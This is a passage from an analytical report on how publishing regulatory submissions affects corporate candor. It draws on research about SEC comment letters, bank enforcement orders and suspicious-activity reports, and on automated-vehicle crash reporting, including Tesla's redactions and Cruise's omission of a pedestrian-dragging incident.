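Companies were also less likely to have to restate the reports concerned after public reviews than after private ones. They wrote longer explanations after public reviews, though the extra text may be boilerplate. Discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends on managers' estimates and is easiest to manipulate, rose after private reviews and stayed level after public ones, so they did not fall in either case.

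To test whether investors reacted more strongly simply because they trusted a company that the SEC had just checked, Duro and colleagues looked only at the period between the SEC's first and last letters, when the public did not yet know about the review. They found similar results, so companies must have begun to change their reports before the public could read the letters. For example, the bank Bear Stearns received a letter about its subprime mortgages on September 27, 2007, and added details of its losses to a report it filed on October 10. It might have done so anyway, because the mortgage market was collapsing.

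The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a more serious complication, because it changed much of American accounting two years before the SEC changed its policy. Comparing each company with itself shortly before the review controls for any general improvement in accounts, but not for any improvement the Act may have caused in the reviews themselves. Companies did not hurry to file before August 1 to escape publicity, but they had little more than five weeks to do so.

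The "private" letters were also only partly private, since anyone could request them, though the wait was long. SEC Insight had more than 6,000 requests pending in 2004, and the SEC did not finish with the requests from fiscal year 2003 until May 2006. The study therefore compares prompt, free publication with slow release to a few persistent readers, and it may understate the effect of moving from complete secrecy to publication.

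The effect was stronger in companies with more "dedicated" institutional investors, who watch companies' reports closely, and in reviews that raised more substantive issues. An earlier version of the study, *Does the Public Disclosure of the SEC's Oversight Actions Matter?* (Ormazabal, Duro and Heese, 2017), also found a stronger effect in companies with more independent directors. This fits the discipline claim, since publication should matter most where capable people are reading.

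Duro and colleagues also conclude that reviews had only a weak effect on companies' reporting before the SEC began publishing them. This counts against the idea that secrecy made the process work well. Companies may have been very frank with SEC staff in private, but if so, their accounts reflected little of that frankness.

### A more careful regulator

Publication also exposed the SEC staff's work to outside readers, so some of the improvement may have come from staff working harder. Duro and colleagues could not determine whether this happened. After 2004 the SEC assigned relatively more supervisors to reviews, but its letters became shorter and covered fewer accounting topics.

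Rui Guo and Xiaoli Tian's *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (Duke University, 2024) found clearer signs of extra effort in computer records of which company filings SEC staff opened. After publication began, staff opened more filings, read more of the documents in each, and finished reviews sooner.

Hutton and colleagues examined which companies the SEC questioned between 1997 and 2015. Before the SEC began publishing its comment letters, companies that later had to restate their accounts were no more likely than others to receive one. After publication began, they were 12.9% more likely. Companies that gave more money to political campaigns had been less likely to receive a letter, but became more likely to once letters were published. Neither shift appeared in the two years between the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's new policy, so the Act probably did not cause them.

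In the reporting model, this raises q, the chance that someone detects concealment. It also makes better accounts poor evidence that companies have become more candid, because accounts can improve when SEC staff ask harder questions of the right companies, even if every company is as guarded as before.

### Shareholders' lawyers

Publication also raised P, the cost of publicity, because the letters proved useful to people suing companies. Hutton and colleagues found that shareholder lawsuits and comment letters concerned the same company and year more often after the change. The raw share of company-years with both rose only from 2.3% just before the change to 2.5% after it, so the finding depends on statistical adjustments for other differences. But when they replaced comment letters with SEC investigations, which the agency does not publish, they found no significant change.

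Hutton and colleagues also examined 382 shareholder lawsuits filed after the SEC began publishing its comment letters, all against companies that had received one. Courts were less likely to dismiss suits filed after the company's letter was published than suits filed before, and the later suits settled for more money. Hutton and colleagues conclude that the letters helped lawyers pick stronger cases. However, the timing of the suits was not random, and lawyers who sue within days of a fall in the share price may bring weaker cases for reasons unrelated to the letters.

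The SEC increased the legal risk by asking every company under review to promise not to use the review as a defence in securities lawsuits. The American Bar Association's committee objected that a shareholder could quote a hostile SEC question in court, while the company could not point out that the staff had later dropped the question. The SEC stopped asking for the promise in 2016. Until then, a company's lawyer had good reason to treat each reply as evidence that shareholders might use against the company.

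### What happened to the replies

None of these studies measured whether companies' replies became vaguer or whether lawyers wrote more of them. Hutton and colleagues could not have done so, because the SEC gave them only names and dates for the older reviews.

Reviews became shorter after publication began, falling from an average of 114 days to 71. This contradicts the American Bar Association committee's worry that publication would slow them. It is weaker evidence about candor, because a review can end quickly if the company answers fully, if the staff ask less, or if the two sides settle the matter by telephone. A telephone call may be just as frank as a letter, but it leaves less of a record for other SEC staff or a court to consult later.

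Companies have a reason to write clear replies. Those whose first reply is hard to read tend to wait longer for the SEC's response and are more likely to have to restate or amend the filing, though this may be because their accounts had more problems to begin with.

Companies can also withhold part of a reply from the public while still showing it to the SEC. Under Rule 83, a company sends one complete version and one redacted version, and the SEC publishes only the redacted one. The company does not have to justify the redactions until someone requests the missing passages under FOIA, according to Mondaq's *Practical suggestions for dealing with public availability of SEC comment letters*. The SEC's own letters get no such protection, so a careless question from the staff could reveal what the company had redacted.

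One early sign suggested that the predicted flood of confidentiality requests might not come. In 2003 a commercial database began to include companies' replies, which made them much easier to find. In 2004 Alan Beller, who ran the SEC division that conducts the reviews, said that blanket requests for confidentiality had not risen significantly. But he said this before the SEC itself began to publish the replies online, where more people could see them than through the database.

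A large rise in requests to redact would not show that companies had become less candid with the regulator, because the SEC still receives the complete version. Companies might even have become more candid, if they put facts in the redacted part that they would otherwise have left out. Some of what companies redact has commercial value. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) reports that companies that redacted information when they first sold shares to the public were more profitable and grew faster than others in their industry over the next three years. This may be because successful companies have more secrets to protect, but it does not suggest that most were hiding bad news.

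The SEC also seems to review companies more closely when they withhold more from the public. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that companies that redact their important contracts receive more comment letters and take longer to resolve them. The pattern is stronger for letters about commercially sensitive information.

Researchers could still test directly whether publication changed the replies, because the SEC's cut-off for publishing replies depended on when a company filed its report, not when it wrote its reply. In October 2004, a company that had filed in late July could expect its reply to stay out of the public database, while one that had filed in early August could expect the SEC to publish it. Researchers could request the unpublished replies and compare the two groups by counting specific figures, redactions, mentions of telephone calls and signatures by outside lawyers. The sample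 might be small, since most companies file their annual reports early in the year.

### Regulation FD

Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, provides better evidence that legal risk can make managers say less. It bars listed companies from giving important unpublished information to selected outsiders, such as stock analysts, without telling everyone else. In its first high-profile lawsuit under the rule, the SEC failed to convince the court that managers had broken it in private meetings with analysts.

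*The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers' Private Communications* found that managers told analysts significantly more in private after this ruling. Some of the increase was probably selective disclosure that the rule was written to prohibit. But the study found that managers probably also shared more information that had always been legal to share. They had apparently been saying less than the rule allowed, perhaps because it is hard to judge mid-conversation which facts a court would later consider important.

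A company's lawyers might be similarly cautious about a reply that shareholders could quote against it. But the comparison is limited, because managers can end a conversation with an analyst whenever they like, whereas a company that gives the SEC an evasive answer is likely to get another letter. Also, the managers' risk of punishment for speaking changed, not the size of their audience.

### From accounts to safety evidence

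Share prices made it possible to test the effect of publication on accounts, because investors react to a profit figure within days and thousands of companies publish one every quarter. Safety reports have no equivalent measure. If a regulator published its questions to a maker of truck brakes, it might have to wait years before there were enough accidents to tell whether the maker's later reports had become more informative.

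Accounts are also unusually easy to check. Outside auditors examine them under common standards, and a company that gets them wrong may have to publish a correction. Few safety files go through anything comparable. Outside readers might therefore be more useful for checking safety files than accounts, because nobody else has checked the files, or less useful, because they have no independent figures to compare the files with.

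Companies had also written their annual reports for the public from the start. When the SEC published its letters, a company could satisfy both the staff and its investors by improving its annual report. If a regulator began publishing safety files that had always been confidential, a company would have to decide how much to keep including in them.

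## Bank enforcement orders and suspicious-activity reports

American banks tell the government much that the public never sees. Examiners read their loan files and question their managers, and banks file millions of secret reports on customers who may be laundering money. In 1989 Congress made one part of this exchange public, the formal orders that regulators issue against troubled banks. As with SEC comment letters, publication revealed the regulator's work as well as the firm's problems.

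### Orders that became public

From 1966, regulators could order a bank to raise capital, improve its lending or stop an unsafe practice. They usually did so only after an examination and after informal pressure had failed, and they kept the orders secret. After the large bank Continental Illinois failed in 1984, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed publishing the orders so that depositors could monitor banks. Banks warned that publication would cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the idea. The proposal stalled until a wave of failures among savings-and-loan associations, which mainly made home loans, led Congress to pass the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA) in August 1989. The law required regulators to publish every final order.

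Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared orders from before and after FIRREA made them public. The FDIC and the National Archives turned down their requests for the old orders, but FIRREA also required regulators to publish a notice whenever they ended an order. For example, the notice for an order issued secretly in 1987 and lifted in 1990 showed the bank, the type of order and its original date. Kleymenova and Tomy later found some orders from 1983 and 1984 in the National Archives.

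After 1989, regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner. They also relied more on signals that outsiders could see, such as a bank's capital and bad loans. The orders became longer and more complex and contained more boilerplate.

Two earlier drafts contain provisional estimates of the size of these effects. The first column below comes from Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, and the second from a later draft described in Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. A bank with "many" bad loans is at the 75th percentile, and one with "few" is at the 25th.

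| | 2019 draft | Later draft | Published article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an order after 1989 | 5 times as high | – | Higher |
| Likelihood of an order with many bad loans, relative to few | 1.27 times before, 1.81 after | 1.48 times before, 1.75 after | Public signals matter more |
| Length of orders | – | 46% more words | Longer |
| Uninsured deposits after a published order | Down 24.9% | – | Down |
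| Time from order to failure | – | Nearly nine months shorter | Shorter |

The drafts need to be read with caution because the increase in regulators' reliance on bad loans (second row) is half as large in the later draft as in the earlier one. The fivefold rise in the first row is probably too high because the 2019 draft could not count orders for which regulators never published a notice, such as one issued in 1985 and lifted in 1988.

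### Why the orders contained more boilerplate

The claim that publication makes firms less candid predicts more boilerplate, but the regulators wrote the boilerplate in this case. Banks' answers to examiners stayed secret, and Kleymenova and Tomy did not study them.

The finding still gives some indirect support to the claim that publication makes firms less candid. A regulator that publishes a blunt order risks criticism or a lawsuit. If that risk pushed its staff towards standard wording, a bank would have a stronger reason to write the same way, because it could also lose depositors. But an examiner who gets a vague answer can ask again, which limits how much the bank gains from vagueness.

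Publicity may not fully explain the drafting either. FIRREA also raised penalties, and Arthur Beamon, who ran the FDIC's enforcement section, told Congress in 1990 that he expected the people who had to pay them to fight harder in court. Staff who expect a court case have reason to write long, standardised documents even if nobody publishes them. The notices that ended old orders did not include the orders' full text, so the comparison of wording presumably relies on the documents from 1983 and 1984. Legal drafting may have changed in the meantime for other reasons. The newer orders also contained more numbers, according to Chicago Booth, so they may have become more specific in some passages and less informative in others.

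### The savings-and-loan crisis

The crisis that produced FIRREA also made regulators look lax, which could have made them stricter even if their orders had stayed unpublished. The law also gave them wider powers, and Beamon expected formal actions to increase for that reason. The FDIC started 236 formal actions in 1987, 223 in 1988 and 207 in 1989, so its enforcement was not already increasing when the law passed.

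In their 2019 draft, Kleymenova and Tomy replaced the years just after the law with 1994 to mid-1998 and got similar results. They also tried to account for how closely regulators watched each bank. Neither check removes the effect of the new powers, which were still in force in 1998.

Comparing counties better separates the effect of publicity from the effect of those powers. In the later draft, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with higher news circulation, and intervened 31% faster there. FIRREA's powers and penalties applied everywhere, so they do not easily explain why regulators changed more in these counties. The counties may have differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that regulators responded to the prospect of public attention.

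### Deposits and failures

Publication also reduced the banks' deposits. The 24.9% fall in uninsured deposits in the 2019 draft comes from comparing banks under published orders with similar banks that had no order. Some of that fall must reflect the banks' actual problems, and insured deposits also fell, by 15%, although their owners had much less to fear. The draft's comparison between published and secret orders isolates the effect of publicity better. Total deposits fell by 3.2% to 7% more when the order was public.

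The published article found that after 1989, banks under enforcement orders failed sooner, even though their capital and loan quality improved. Withdrawals may have hastened some of these failures. But closing a hopeless bank sooner can save the deposit insurance fund money, so earlier failure is not necessarily bad.

The loss of deposits matters more for candor because it is the kind of market reaction that Prescott and Slivinski expected to discourage banks from sharing bad news. Since 1989, bankers have had to fear it even in confidential examinations, where their admissions can contribute to a published order. None of these studies measured whether bankers became less frank.

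### Why examinations stay secret

FIRREA did not make public the documents that record what bankers tell examiners. In a 1997 letter, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained that Congress had exempted examination reports from freedom of information requests because they are sensitive. Regulators also give more than 8,500 banks and other lenders "highly confidential" scores called CAMELS ratings, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

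Courts protect these documents through a bank examination privilege, which they justify by the need for candor. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a New England banking group, claimed its officers had misled them about bad loans. They demanded the examiners' reports on the group and notes of interviews with its staff. A lower court ordered the regulators to hand over the reports, mainly because the bank already had copies.

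The D.C. Circuit held that this was the wrong test, since a bank has to read a report to respond to it. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that supervision consists of continuous, informal comment and response, so managers must be forthcoming and examiners must be frank. He noted that the OCC had issued only 83 cease-and-desist orders in 1991 while supervising about 3,800 national banks. This is a good argument that supervisors depend on conversation. But the court relied on "practical necessity" and earlier cases to conclude that these conversations would suffer without the privilege, and it cited no evidence of how bankers behave.

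Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had asked for such evidence in the dispute over the nuclear industry's reports, was on the panel, and neither she nor Buckley wrote a separate opinion. Bank examination's much longer tradition of secrecy may explain the difference, but it does not show what would happen without secrecy.

The privilege also protects examiners more than bankers. It covers the agency's opinions and recommendations but not facts, and the court upheld an order to release the factual parts of the interview notes. Shareholders could therefore obtain facts that Fleet's staff had told examiners, while the examiners' opinions of the bank might stay secret. A judge can order even those opinions released for a good enough reason. The factors the judge must weigh include whether disclosure would make government employees timid, but not whether it would make bankers timid.

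Every federal circuit now recognises the bank examination privilege, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*. Bankers know that some of what they tell examiners could still reach a hostile litigant, yet examinations continue. This suggests that supervision can continue despite limited disclosure, but it doesn't show how candid bankers are.

Supervisors make much the same argument as the courts. In August 2026 the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) called confidentiality "necessary for the candid information exchange" with banks, without citing a study. It also proposed relaxing some of the rules. Banks could share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026).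 Heightened protection would last at most 25 years, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

If old examination records become public, researchers could check whether managers of banks that later failed had told examiners about the loans that caused the failures. That would show how candid bankers were when the records were secret.

### Suspicious-activity reports

Banks must also report transactions that look like money laundering or other financial crime. They send these suspicious-activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which makes them available to law enforcement. A bank may not tell the customer about a report, and the law protects the bank from lawsuits for filing one. Secrecy would be necessary even if it did not make banks more candid, because a launderer who learned of a report could move the money.

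These reports mostly concern the conduct of customers, so banks usually have less to hide than a company describing its own product. With no publicity and no risk of a customer's lawsuit, R + P in the reporting rule is little more than the cost of the paperwork. Banks still sometimes fail to file. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) lists resulting fines of $25 million for Riggs Bank, $24 million for Arab Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank.

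The number of suspicious-activity reports filed each year is growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million for fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, for fiscal year 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.2 million. The difference in twelve-month periods alone is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 700,000 between the two 2025 totals. Ten institutions filed about 45% of all reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

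### Crying wolf

Takáts built a model to explain how a very large number of reports can leave the government knowing less. In the model, a bank checks each transfer, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The authorities fine the bank if they later prove laundering that it did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and that the bank's checks correctly classify 90% of both laundering and legal transfers. The checks will flag nine of the laundering transfers and 99 of the 990 legal ones. If the bank reports only these 108 transfers, 1 report in 12 is of real laundering. If it reports all 1,000, the authorities receive one more genuine case and 891 more false alarms, and the proportion falls to 1 in 100. They learn no more than they would from no reports at all,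 because the bank has not told them which transfers to look at.

The size of the fine determines what the bank does. In simplified form, the bank reports a transfer if

c ≤ βIF

where c is the cost of filing, β is the probability that the transfer is laundering given the bank's signal, I is the chance that the authorities uncover laundering that the bank did not report, and F is the fine. Let c be $100 and I be 5%. For a transfer that looks suspicious, β is 1 in 12, so the bank reports it once the fine reaches $24,000. For one that looks innocent, β is only 1 in 892, but once the fine reaches about $1.8 million the bank reports that too.

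Takáts proposes lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report. With a fine of $2 million, failing to report an innocent-looking transfer costs the bank an expected $112, while reporting it costs $100, so the bank reports it. A $20 fee would raise the cost of reporting to $120, so the bank would stop reporting innocent-looking transfers but still report all suspicious-looking ones.

Keeping reports secret would not prevent this problem, because the argument does not depend on publicity. A safety regulator could also create it by punishing omissions severely and never punishing padding. The maker of truck brakes might then submit every test it had ever run, with the cold-chamber failures somewhere in the middle. The file would be complete and accurate, but the regulator could easily miss those failures.

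In the model, a bank cannot tell the government how suspicious it is. Real reports include a narrative, where a bank can say whether its suspicion is strong or it is filing as a precaution, if it is willing to put that in writing.

### Evidence of over-reporting

Takáts noted that American fines had risen in the ten years before his paper, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001. Banks filed more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions fell, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Regulators had also begun to complain of "defensive filing". This fits the model but is weak evidence, because estimates of laundering are rough and prosecutors may have had other priorities.

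Enforcement had better results in a study of Italian banks, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which used data on the quality of reports as well as their number. Banks reported more after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed it with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be consistent with Takáts's model, in which a bank under little pressure stays silent even about suspicious transfers, so some extra pressure produces useful reports, and over-reporting begins only when the penalties become too high. Italian banks may not have reached that point. The study suggests that inspectors can improve secret reports without publishing them.

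### How many reports get used

Agencies searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025, though that data also includes automatic reports of large cash transactions. An investigator who searches for a suspect's name does not have to read the rest, so useless reports may do less harm than the model implies. They still make it harder to find a suspect nobody is looking for yet.

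The tax authority's criminal investigators opened 11.7% of their cases that year because of a report in FinCEN's data, and 89.3% of those began with a suspicious-activity report, so such reports started about one case in ten. FinCEN also says that in 88.6% of the cases, a main suspect appeared in at least one report of some kind. This proves less, because investigators may have found the report after the case began, and it may have contained nothing new to them.

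FBI figures suggest that any one agency connects only a small share of suspicious-activity reports to its cases. Across five FBI programs, including organised crime and terrorism, about 20,100 reports named people under investigation, or roughly 0.4% of a year's filings. This percentage doesn't measure how many reports are useful, because 464 agencies can search the data and a report may help years later.

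FinCEN's own survey was much more positive, with 90% of respondents saying the data helped them identify new leads. But only people who use the search tool answered, and FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. Respondents were also judging the data as a whole, which can be valuable even if most individual reports are not. FinCEN could find out how informative a typical report is by giving investigators a random sample and asking whether each report contained anything they could use.

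## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Companies that build automated vehicles have been legally required to file public safety reports for longer than any other AI companies. California has required reports since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required crash reports nationwide since 2021. A crash report describes the company's own product, unlike a bank's suspicious-activity report, which describes a customer. Anyone can download most of a crash report.

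### The Standing General Order

NHTSA served its Standing General Order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

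NHTSA already collected some reports of deaths and injuries, but manufacturers sent them only quarterly and only when someone had claimed a defect. Manufacturers also did not have to state whether the vehicle had an automated system, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. The second took effect in May 2023 and mostly wrote down existing practice and informal agreements with the industry, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). The third, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), made larger changes and has been in force since June 16, 2025.

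| Crash | Second amendment | Third amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| An airbag inflates | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | Five days, automated driving only |
| Any other crash with automated driving | Monthly | Monthly, but not for some minor crashes |
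| No crashes that month | Report saying so | No report |

A company has to report a crash once it hears of one from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. This makes it harder to delay a report by claiming to be still investigating. But NHTSA does not require the company to look for further details, so it can still avoid learning more than it wants to report.

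The industry objected that the one-day deadline kept staff on call at weekends and made errors more likely. NHTSA agreed to drop it, partly because its own follow-up often took several days, and partly because most companies contacted it directly as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. Publication therefore hasn't stopped companies from talking to the regulator. However, they may say things in those conversations that they leave out of their published reports, and the public cannot compare the two.

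Lawyers also seem to be routinely involved in reporting. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours of work, including one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, an information systems manager and a lawyer. The estimate does not show what the lawyer changes, or whether companies would involve one if the reports were secret.

### Which companies redact their reports

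A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA publishes the rest, apart from personal information. In its order, NHTSA also tells companies that they have no assurance of privacy for the other parts. This matters because the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling left open whether information can count as confidential without such an assurance.

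NHTSA asks companies to mark only the passages of a narrative that are confidential, but Tesla has often marked the entire narrative. The figures below come from two counts by Electrek, a news site that has campaigned against Tesla's redactions: *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* (May 2026) and *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (last updated October 15, 2026).

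| Company | Type of system | Crash narratives redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Driver assistance | 99.9% |
| GM, Ford, Honda, Toyota | Driver assistance | Almost none |
| Tesla | Automated driving | All 17 until 2026, then none of them |
| Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility | Automated driving | Detailed narratives published |

These differences do not measure candor, because NHTSA receives the complete narrative whether or not it is published. Tesla's hidden narratives could be franker than Waymo's public ones, or much vaguer. The redactions do keep information from state governments, though. NHTSA said in May 2026 that federal law prevented it from sharing the confidential passages with them, in reply to concerns about public access raised by the Virginia and Texas transport departments, among others.

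Tesla argued that publishing its crash narratives would harm it financially because competitors could use them to assess its progress. Its competitors have published narratives about similar systems for years, which suggests that a narrative need not reveal much of commercial value. The vehicle's software version might reveal more, but a company can redact that separately.

### Seventeen narratives that became public

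In 2026 Tesla refiled its 17 robotaxi crash reports without the redactions. The crashes happened in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026. In seven, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward. In six, the Tesla hit a stationary object, such as a chain or a trailer hitch, while driving itself.

Two crashes were more embarrassing because in each, a remote operator took over a stuck robotaxi and drove it into something. In the July 2025 crash, the operator increased the car's speed, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A reader who saw only the reports' public fields would probably have blamed the automated system for both crashes.

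The secrecy therefore hid facts that helped Tesla as well as facts that hurt it. The unravelling that economists predict did not happen quickly. Tesla withheld its narratives for nearly a year while its rivals published theirs, even though many of its crashes were other drivers' fault. Readers could infer little about what the narratives contained from Tesla's silence.

Comparing the new versions with the originals would also test directly whether publication changes what a company writes. NHTSA holds two narratives of each crash, one that Tesla wrote when it was asking for secrecy and one that it filed for the public. If publicity made Tesla more guarded, the public one should be vaguer or omit facts. The two remote-operator crashes show that Tesla did not remove every unfavourable fact, but only someone with both versions could tell whether it removed others.

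A second comparison would use crashes that happened after Tesla stopped redacting its narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a short but specific public summary from September 2026, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. NHTSA could check whether Tesla's narratives have generally become shorter since the change.

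### What readers can learn from redacted reports

Tesla still redacts nearly all its driver-assistance narratives. It accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports on these systems, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Electrek believes Tesla drivers also cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's drivers, so the high count does not show that Tesla's system is more dangerous. NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports.

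The open fields still include the city, month, time, vehicle model, speed before the crash and whether the system was engaged. Electrek's reporters have used these to match redacted reports to local news stories. By October 2026 they had identified nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

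In one case, a Tesla stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, at 3 a.m. on October 31, 2025, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. The Tesla's driver died. The federal report showed that driver assistance was engaged and that the car's speed was 0 miles per hour. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* notes that the system might have braked for a nonexistent obstacle, or might have stopped because the driver had fallen ill or asleep. The report's redacted narrative might explain why the car stopped, if Tesla knew the reason and included it.

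Outsiders can also look for crashes that are missing from the data. Police and newspapers record most fatal crashes independently, which gives readers a much better check than they have on a secret laboratory study. Electrek noticed that a fatal crash in New Jersey was missing from the federal data, and the crash appeared in the next release. The company may have filed it in the normal way, but the example shows how outsiders could discover an omission. NHTSA makes similar checks using police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. In May 2026 it declined to require independent verification of companies' reports, because that would delay the reports and add to the companies' work.

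Late reports are better evidence of a problem with Tesla's submissions than redactions are, because they deprive the regulator of information in a way that redactions do not. By late September 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). The delays could have come from deliberate reluctance or from a fault in how Tesla collected crash data, and the dates alone don't show which.

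According to NHTSA, some companies also reported driver assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, under earlier versions of the order. Publication did not prevent these mistakes, but it gave outsiders a chance to notice them.

### What Cruise left out

The most serious known omission concerned Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise later explained that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Safety regulators needed to know about the dragging because it revealed a fault in the software.

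Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next. Its report found that many Cruise employees, including senior managers, knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with regulators the following day. They gave different audiences different parts of the story:

- **Journalists** heard that another driver had caused the crash and that the Cruise car had braked. The video Cruise showed them ended before the dragging, and the company did not correct this account once it knew more.
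- **NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)** were supposed to see the full 45-second video. Internet problems meant that only part of it came through, according to Electrek (2024), and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud.
- **The California Public Utilities Commission**, which also regulates robotaxis, heard about the crash but not the dragging.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, which the Standing General Order required, and a poor connection cannot explain that omission.

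On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the details in its early meetings with regulators (Self Drive News). The Justice Department and the SEC opened investigations (Smart Cities Dive). Cruise later paid penalties to the Utilities Commission and NHTSA. It also paid a criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

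### Why Cruise left it out

Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intentionally deceived regulators (SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024)). It blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, and criticised the company for assuming that a video could replace a full explanation. Cruise tried to play the whole video, which supports this conclusion, since people trying to hide the dragging would not normally try to show it.

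But the firm was judging the conduct of its own clients. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. The later admission to prosecutors is also hard to reconcile with the finding on intent. Companies sometimes make admissions to end a case, so this one doesn't prove what any particular employee was thinking, but it makes the motive less certain than the report suggested.

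Fear of publicity explains part of the omission. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for a crash another driver had started, and they gave regulators much the same message. This is direct evidence that concern about the press can make a company less candid with regulators.

The Cruise case is weak evidence against publishing mandatory submissions. Cruise's staff also failed to mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian in private meetings with regulators, where they had no published report to worry about. They could have asked NHTSA to keep the written report's narrative confidential, as Tesla did. Journalists were already covering the crash, so a confidential report would not have removed the pressure that shaped Cruise's account.

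Poor internal control best explains why the written report left out the dragging. Many employees knew about it, but nobody made sure that the person describing the crash to NHTSA included it. Legal caution is a weaker explanation, because omitting the dragging exposed Cruise to much greater legal risk than describing it. A cautious lawyer might instead have added qualifications about the software or the victim's injuries.

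The reporting model also predicts that Cruise would disclose the dragging. The car had recorded it, and investigators were bound to ask for the video, so q, the chance of detection, was close to one. The penalty for concealment included losing the permits that Cruise's business depended on. The company still failed to report the dragging, probably because nobody was carefully weighing the consequences in the first days after the crash. Higher penalties may do little to make a company disclose more in those circumstances. A checkbox on the form for whether the vehicle moved after the collision might have been more effective.

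Cruise released all 195 pages of Quinn Emanuel's report in January 2024. A judge at the Utilities Commission had ordered the company to attach the findings to a settlement motion, according to Cruise (2024). Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, read five news stories about it and suspected that the writers of four had not read the report.

### California's disengagement reports

California's older reporting system shows how companies can affect a published number without leaving out a crash. From 2014 the state required companies testing automated vehicles to report their "disengagements" each year. These were instances in which the system failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. The DMV published the results, and journalists used them to rank companies by miles driven between disengagements.

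Critics complained that companies could influence this number. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles and its test drivers take control ten times, which gives one disengagement per 10,000 miles. If the company decides that five of these disengagements were precautionary and leaves them out, its figure doubles to 20,000 miles, although its cars drove no differently. It could also improve the figure by testing on quiet suburban roads.

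Companies could easily have counted disengagements differently without lying, because the regulator described its own rule in two ways. The former regulation, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered deactivations when the technology failed or when safe operation required them. The California DMV later described the same rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

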